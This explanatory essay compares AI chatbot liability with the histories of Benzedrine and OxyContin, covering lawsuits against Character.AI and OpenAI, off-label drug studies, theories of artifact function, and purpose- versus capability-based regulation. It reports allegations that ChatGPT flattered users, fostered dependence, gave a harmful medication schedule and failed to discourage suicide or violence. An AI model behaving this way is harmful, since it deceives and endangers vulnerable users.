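The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as weak age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

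That distinction is hard to apply because a chatbot's design affects the world almost entirely through what the chatbot writes. If a company trains a model to be affectionate and the model tells a lonely boy that it loves him, the company can defend the message as speech even if his family attributes it to a design choice.

The ruling also came early in the case, when Conway was deciding whether to dismiss the suit. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would be enough to win. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. California judges can consider that reasoning but do not have to follow it.

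The declared use would have mattered in a different way if the case had gone to trial. Character.AI offered its characters for company and entertainment, so it could not easily have called an emotional attachment to one of them an unintended use. OpenAI has a somewhat better argument, since it sells ChatGPT for almost everything and Adam Raine began with homework. But a company that sells a product so broadly has trouble explaining which uses it did not expect, and the same problem arises in paragraph 12 of the EU draft.

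### Other private suits

Foreseeability is also at issue in a newer suit against OpenAI, brought by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. OpenAI can foresee that a few of its users will plan violence. Whether it could have identified this one depends on what he typed and what its monitoring should have caught, neither of which can be determined from the usage policy.

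In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence. If the schedule exists as they describe it, a general statement that ChatGPT does not replace a doctor would be a fairly weak answer, because the model would have done a specific part of a doctor's work. The parents would still have to prove that she followed the schedule and that it caused her death.

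### The states' suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states coordinated their suits, share lawyers, and filed complaints with long identical passages. The complaints therefore do not represent eight independent investigations.

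The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped with, or failed to discourage, violence and suicide. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Their evidence includes OpenAI's description of who the product is for, such as the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

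Here a company's declared use works against it. In the Raine case, OpenAI cites its terms to argue that Adam should not have been using ChatGPT as he did. The states cite its public assurances to argue that parents had good reason to let their children use it. A court may have to decide which of these statements an ordinary parent would have noticed, and an age rating in an app store is considerably easier to find than a clause in the terms of service.

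The states' main claim may be easier to prove than a product defect, because it depends on whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading. The states also object that OpenAI's models flatter users and imitate human emotion, which they see as a way to keep people dependent. They would need internal documents or testimony to show that OpenAI wanted people to become dependent, since a model can learn flattery because people rate flattering answers highly.

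OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The states' allegations remain unproven. Courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims separately, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another over the same sentence in its marketing.

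## How far one drug's history can guide judgments about AI

We remember Benzedrine because its uses changed so much. Few people would read a history of a decongestant that its buyers took only for colds, so anyone who reasons from famous drugs will tend to overestimate how often a drug's uses change. This bias matters for AI because the lawsuits against OpenAI may take years, and in the meantime it is tempting to use a finished story like Benzedrine's to guess what people and companies will do with AI.

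### Whether Benzedrine is typical

Ordinary drugs make a fairer test than Benzedrine. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) used nationally representative American data from 2001 to find which diagnoses doctors treated with 160 common drugs. They classed each pairing of drug and diagnosis as FDA-approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support. Off-label use made up 21 percent of all use of these drugs.

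For common drugs as a group, the label covered about four uses in five, but for some drugs it covered far fewer. Gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, was used off-label about 83 percent of the time, and amitriptyline, an older antidepressant, 81 percent. Benzedrine tablets were probably more like these two than like the average drug, although SKF's sales figures do not show what patients took the tablets for.

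About 73 percent of off-label use, and 96 percent for psychiatric drugs, had little or no scientific support. By that standard, the evidence for giving Benzedrine to mildly depressed people was not unusually weak.

The 21 percent figure covers one point in time, so it leaves out any use that began off-label but had since won approval. If Radley and colleagues had surveyed doctors in 1938 and treated the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry's decisions as approval, they would have counted mild depression as an approved use of Benzedrine, and the drug's uses would have looked fairly stable just after their biggest change.

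Benzedrine was evidently not unusual in acquiring new uses. Researchers who searched five years of medical literature on 29 drugs approved in 1998 found 143 new uses, or almost five per drug. Practising clinicians had discovered 82 of them (57 percent) independently of drug companies and university researchers. The study relied partly on the clinicians' own accounts of who had the idea, and publication doesn't show that a use works or that many doctors adopted it. Benzedrine did differ from most drugs in how many people took it for its new uses, often without seeing a doctor.

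### When leaving the label is dangerous

*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale et al., 2016) covers 46,021 patients in Quebec whose doctors recorded the reason for each new prescription. Patients had 19.7 adverse drug events, meaning harms from a medicine, per 10,000 months of off-label treatment, compared with 12.5 for approved uses. After adjustment for other differences, the estimated risk was 44 percent higher for off-label use.

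Almost all of that extra risk came from poorly supported uses. Off-label uses that lacked strong evidence carried a 54 percent higher risk than approved uses, while those with strong evidence carried a 10 percent higher risk, which could easily have been chance. The 10 percent estimate is imprecise because most off-label prescriptions were poorly supported. Figures from HMP Global Learning Network imply that only about 3,400 of the 151,305 prescriptions were both off-label and well supported, and their true risk could be anywhere from 12 percent lower to 38 percent higher than that of approved uses. Doctors may also have prescribed off-label more often to patients who were already doing badly.

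If the result holds, a use is not dangerous merely because the label omits it, and Benzedrine fits this fairly well. The Council accepted the drug for mild depression on weak evidence, while its use to calm restless children, which SKF barely promoted, became a standard treatment. Likewise, when a developer adds health advice to its model's intended uses, the advice does not get any better, and somebody still has to test it.

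### OxyContin and the people who switched

Benzedrine's history is least informative about what happens when a company makes its product harder to misuse, because nobody counted inhaler users before and after the maker changed the inhaler. Researchers have much better data on OxyContin, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each pill released a large dose over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed it got the whole dose at once. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that the original label falsely claimed a lower potential for abuse, and that this claim was central to Purdue's marketing.

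In 2010 Purdue introduced a harder OxyContin pill that turns to gel when wet, and it stopped shipping the old one that August. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent over the next four years, while heroin deaths more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

The two trends could have been a coincidence, since police were also closing corrupt pain clinics and states were monitoring prescriptions more closely. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states with high and low OxyContin misuse. Starting the year after the change, heroin deaths rose most where people had misused OxyContin most, as would be expected if the new pill was pushing people to heroin. Before 2010, heroin deaths had followed nearly the same path in both groups. Misuse of other painkillers did not predict the rise. The researchers estimate that the new pill may account for as much as 80 percent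 of the increase in heroin deaths up to 2013. They found no net effect on overdose deaths, because the extra heroin deaths roughly cancelled out the fall in deaths from other opioids.

The reformulation's effects look worse in later data. NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020) summarises a follow-up by Powell and Pacula, which found that states with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 also had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs from about 2013. By 2017 the reformulation had raised overdose deaths overall in those states. Powell and Pacula infer that people looking for a replacement had helped illegal drug markets grow.

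Other researchers disagree about heroin. Alpert and colleagues cite a review which argued that heroin use was already rising before 2010, but they reply that the earlier rise was slight and does not explain the sharp break that year. *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (Wolff, Dowd and colleagues, 2020) is harder for them to answer. It uses survey data on 81,400 adults who had misused painkillers before the reformulation, and compares those who had misused OxyContin with those who had misused only other painkillers. After 2010, the OxyContin group had 21 percent lower odds of misusing painkillers and 58 percent lower odds of starting heroin, relative to the others.

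Both studies may be partly right. A household survey misses people who have died and many who are homeless or in prison, and those are the people most likely to have moved to heroin. And if heroin became easier to buy where OxyContin had been popular, it became easier for the comparison group to buy too, which would hide some of the harm. On balance, the state comparison is better evidence about deaths, but the 80 percent figure is best read as an upper limit.

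MDedge's *Reworked OxyContin fails to cut overall opioid abuse, FDA panel says* reports that FDA advisers reviewed Purdue's own studies in September 2020 and voted 20 to 7 that the new, harder pill had reduced snorting and injecting. Only two members thought it had reduced overall abuse of the drug, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses. People could still swallow several pills at once. The new pill may have done more to keep newcomers away. A review, *Interventions to Reduce Opioid Use in Youth At-Risk*, reports that new non-medical use of OxyContin among people aged 12 to 21 halved between 2010 and 2012, with no similar fall for other prescription opioids.

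The bitter additive in the Valo inhaler seems to have driven users to inject the drug, and what happened with OxyContin makes that easier to believe. In both cases the deterrent reduced one way of taking the drug, but some users still wanted the effect and turned to alternatives that could be more dangerous. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin reformulation*, found that people also switched to legal substitutes, so a maker that counts only the misuse of its own product will overestimate how much good it has done.

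### Which parts of the story carry over to AI

Benzedrine and general-purpose AI models are most alike in that both could already do more than their makers advertised. Alles felt amphetamine's effect on mood in 1929, years before SKF sold anything for depression. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers think ChatGPT users have been slowly discovering abilities the models already had. But Alles knew about the effect because he had taken the drug, while a developer can release a model without knowing everything it can do. This gives the developer a better excuse than SKF had, at least until the new use shows up in its records.

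Outside experimenters matter at least as much for AI as for drugs. A doctor with an idea for a drug needs a suitable patient and usually weeks of waiting, while someone with an idea for a chatbot can try it right away. Discoveries should also spread faster. Von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong, in *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations*, found that American clinicians who discover new uses for drugs typically put little effort into telling others, although such efforts help generally valuable discoveries spread. This gives a company with an advertising budget a good deal of power over which discoveries catch on. Bradley's finding about children spread slowly without such advertising. Chatbot users can send each other a prompt that works, much as the Minnesota students spread the news about Benzedrine from campus to campus without help from SKF.

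In these cases, the maker was also often looking for a bigger market. Alpert and colleagues describe how Purdue promoted OxyContin as a first treatment for many kinds of long-term pain, when earlier advice had mostly reserved opioids for acute and cancer pain after other drugs had failed. OpenAI built ChatGPT Health for a use that was already popular. The incentive is slightly different for AI, however. SKF had to choose which uses to promote because each needed its own studies, advertisements and Council approval. An AI company can sell one subscription for everything, so it has more reason to keep its declared use vague than to move from one use to the next.

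The comparison is weakest on approval. SKF sold its tablets for two years before the Council accepted them, and that acceptance helped make the new uses respectable. But the Council did make SKF specify "mild" depression, though the company later stretched the word. No similar body reviews most uses of a chatbot. A developer that wants to allow something new can revise its own policy, as several did with election questions.

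Rivals are likely to matter more for AI than they did for Benzedrine. After SKF took the amphetamine out of its inhaler, about five years passed before Valo brought the problem back. Someone refused by one chatbot can try another within a minute, without having to find a dealer or risk arrest like people who switched from OxyContin to heroin. A strict developer could therefore lose customers without preventing much harm. But people dependent on OxyContin had a powerful reason to keep looking, while someone who asks for harmful help on a whim may give up after one refusal. Switching also helps less when the task needs the best model available and its developer refuses.

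To find out how often people switch AI companies, researchers would need records from several companies before and after one of them tightened its rules. They could then copy the design of the OxyContin study and check whether requests to the other companies rose most among the groups that had used the stricter company's models most.

### Where the two products differ

SKF could not see what happened to an inhaler after it left the shop. The developer of a hosted model can examine how people use the model and change it the same week, so the developer has a much better chance of preventing a harmful use. It also has a harder time claiming that it didn't know about the use. This difference disappears once people can download the model, because the developer can then see about as little as SKF could.

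No prescriber stands between a chatbot and its user, so Benzedrine tablets are a poor guide for the period after they became prescription drugs. The inhaler is a closer match because anyone could buy it. Doctors also limited amphetamine use less than one might hope, since most of the people taking it in 1970 had prescriptions. The absence of a prescriber matters more for responsibility. A doctor who prescribes a drug carelessly has training and a licence to lose, while a chatbot's user may be a frightened teenager.

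Amphetamine has also stayed the same, while models change. Evekeo is essentially the drug that doctors gave to narcolepsy patients in the 1930s, so what they learned about it still applies. A test of GPT-4 from 2024 is weak evidence about a chatbot in late 2026. It is therefore harder to show that a use of AI has the kind of strong evidence that protected patients in Quebec, because the evidence starts to go out of date when the developer updates the model. But updates also let a developer fix a bad product. SKF could not make amphetamine less habit-forming, whereas Anthropic halved the rate at which Claude flattered people who asked about their relationships.

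The last difference is that the idea of indication drift is harder to apply to ChatGPT. Benzedrine started with one declared use, nasal congestion, so it is easy to say when people had moved away from it. ChatGPT started as a "research preview" with no particular purpose, so when its users turned from work to personal matters, they had not left any use that OpenAI had declared. The idea fits better where a developer has said something definite, such as Anthropic's statement that it did not design Claude for medical guidance. Where the developer has not, we need another way to decide what the product is for.

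### Whether the maker decides what a thing is for

Philosophers have argued for decades about how the things people make get their functions. The simplest answer is that a thing's function comes from somebody's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* attributes a similar view to Karen Neander, on which a designer gives an object a function by selecting it for an effect that the designer believes or hopes it will have. On this view, SKF could make Benzedrine a decongestant just by designing it as one. But users have intentions too, and someone who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel a function just as easily. The theory therefore has trouble explaining why a shoe is not really a hammer.

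Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, define a use plan as a series of considered actions that someone takes with an object to reach a goal. An effect counts as a function only as part of such a plan. The person must also have good grounds for believing that the object can produce the effect and that the plan works partly because of it. The plan must also pass between people, usually from a designer to users. Their example is aspirin, which is a painkiller for someone who takes a large dose for a headache and a blood thinner for someone who takes a small dose every day.

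The Minnesota students had a good use plan by these rules. They took a tablet, read through the night and told their friends how to do the same, and the plan worked because amphetamine keeps people awake. Students who took the drug to become cleverer also had a plan, but much weaker grounds for thinking it would work.

This theory gives the maker a special but limited role. Houkes and Vermaas define proper use as following a plan that society has made official, typically because recognised designers drew it up. SKF's directions to sniff the inhaler had that status, and the students' plan did not. But society can also grant the status to a plan the maker never thought of, as it did when treating restless children became an approved use. Houkes (2008) argues in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans* that the theory can also accommodate people who ignore the maker's plan completely, including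 cases of creative use, lucky discoveries and unread manuals.

General-purpose products are even harder to fit into the theory. Houkes and Vermaas noticed in 2009 that mobile phones were gaining so many functions that they might be many things at once, and belong to many definite use plans "or none clearly". A chatbot is a more extreme case, because its users make up most of the plans as they type.

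Beth Preston, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, gives the maker's intentions much less weight. For her, a thing's proper function is the effect that explains why people keep making things of that kind. Anything else it does for someone is a system function. People keep making plates because plates hold food, so holding food is their proper function, while a plate used under a flowerpot is serving a system function.

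Companies make amphetamine today because it helps people with ADHD and narcolepsy, so on Preston's account treating those conditions is now its proper function, whatever SKF had in mind when it launched the inhaler. If misuse explains the extra sales of Valo inhalers in Kansas City, getting high was part of the reason the Pfeiffer Company kept making them, and so perhaps part of what they were for. Preston's theory describes how things persist, however, and a proper function need not be a good one.

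By the same test, health advice looks like part of what ChatGPT is for, since it is a very common use and OpenAI has built a product around it. Companionship is so rare in conversations with Claude that it can hardly explain why Anthropic keeps making new versions.

Preston's theory has trouble with completely new inventions. Nobody has copied them yet, so it is hard to say what the first one is for, particularly if it doesn't work. Vermaas and Houkes pressed a version of this objection. Preston replied in *Of marigold beer* (2003) that theories like theirs fail their own first requirement, which is to separate a thing's lasting functions from its accidental ones. She also doubts that purposes come from nowhere. People form the intention to put a plate under a flowerpot only in a society that already has plates and potted plants, and in her view "it no longer seems reasonable to ask which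 came first", the purpose or the function. This describes Benzedrine fairly well in 1937, when SKF, the doctors it funded and their patients were all teaching each other what the tablets were good for.

Recent writing on AI mostly accepts that users help determine what a system is for. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) notes that even philosophers who equate a thing's proper function with its design accept that use can change that function over time. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), which is mainly about what the internal states of AI models represent, proposes that an AI system has a function if people "design, deploy, or use it" for that purpose. A chatbot can therefore have the function of answering factual questions even though its developer trained it to predict the next word. Taken literally, this definition is too broad for deciding what a product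 is for, because one person who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious software would give it a new function.

According to all of these theories, a maker cannot permanently determine a product's function by announcing it. The maker's statement matters most at the beginning, before anyone else has used the product, and less as other people find uses that work. But a theory of function cannot settle who should pay when something goes wrong. We can agree that health advice is part of what ChatGPT is for and still disagree about whether OpenAI, a hospital or the user should check the answers.

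### Regulating by purpose or by capability

Lawmakers can regulate a product by its intended use, as the FDA does when it approves a drug for one disease at a time, or by what it can do.

The EU AI Act mostly follows the first approach. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance, quoted in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, says that the Act's "whole philosophy is based on use cases". The argument for this approach is that the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, so a company that uses a chatbot to plan its Christmas party should not have to meet the same standards as one that uses it to reject job applicants. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made a similar point in September 2024 when he vetoed a state bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. He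 objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a risky setting, and would have covered even basic functions if a large model performed them.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) offers some philosophical support here. It draws on the view that two artefacts designed to do the same thing can differ in identity if people use them in settings with different norms and expectations. That view would help with a puzzle in the CEE Legal Matters article. Suppose OpenAI let only a few large clients use ChatGPT to screen CVs. It would be odd to treat every student's copy as a hiring tool, and easier to say that the large clients have a different system.

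A general product's purpose is hard to determine, though. Savova thinks a provider could argue that failing to prevent a use is different from designing for it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, that argument would largely fail for assistants sold without clear exclusions. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry warns that if one employee breaks the provider's rules by using an office chatbot to screen CVs, the employer might unknowingly become the legal provider of a high-risk system. He calls this a "massive time bomb". The fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

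McKernon and colleagues favour looking at the model itself. Their proposed register would cover the most capable models and record their size, the computing power and data used to train them, and the results of any safety tests. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it. Their main reason is that governments know too little about these models and their risks, and a register would help officials enforce rules and write new ones. Rules based on capability also have an advantage against deliberate misuse, because no developer declares biological weapons as an intended use, and leaving them out of the declaration will not stop someone who wants to make one.

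Capability is hard to measure. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that current research cannot identify every risk from AI. Size and computing power are easier to measure, but they only roughly indicate what a model can do. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. McKernon and colleagues wanted one set just above the models on the market in September 2024, but that threshold would probably cover many ordinary products by now. As Newsom warned, a small specialised model can also be dangerous. A simple program that unfairly rejects job applicants would fall below any sensible threshold.

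Drug law regulates amphetamine by both intended use and capability. The FDA approves it for particular conditions, but since 1971 officials have also limited the total amount that companies can make, because of what the drug can do to people. A drawback of regulating by capability is that the quotas apply to a narcolepsy patient's tablets as well as a dealer's. The EU AI Act also combines the two approaches. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has high-impact capabilities, and it gives the developer extra duties whatever the model's intended use.

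A mixture of rules about purpose and tests of ability seems right for AI, because the harms are so different. Unfair hiring depends on how an employer uses a tool and whether anyone checks it, so rules about purpose suit it well. Help with a biological weapon would be dangerous in almost any setting, so it makes more sense to test for that ability before release. The timing of controls matters most for models that people can download. Officials put amphetamine under strict control almost forty years after it went on sale, and they could still cut the supply because factories had to keep making the pills. The developer of a downloaded model cannot recall the copies, which keep working without any new supply.
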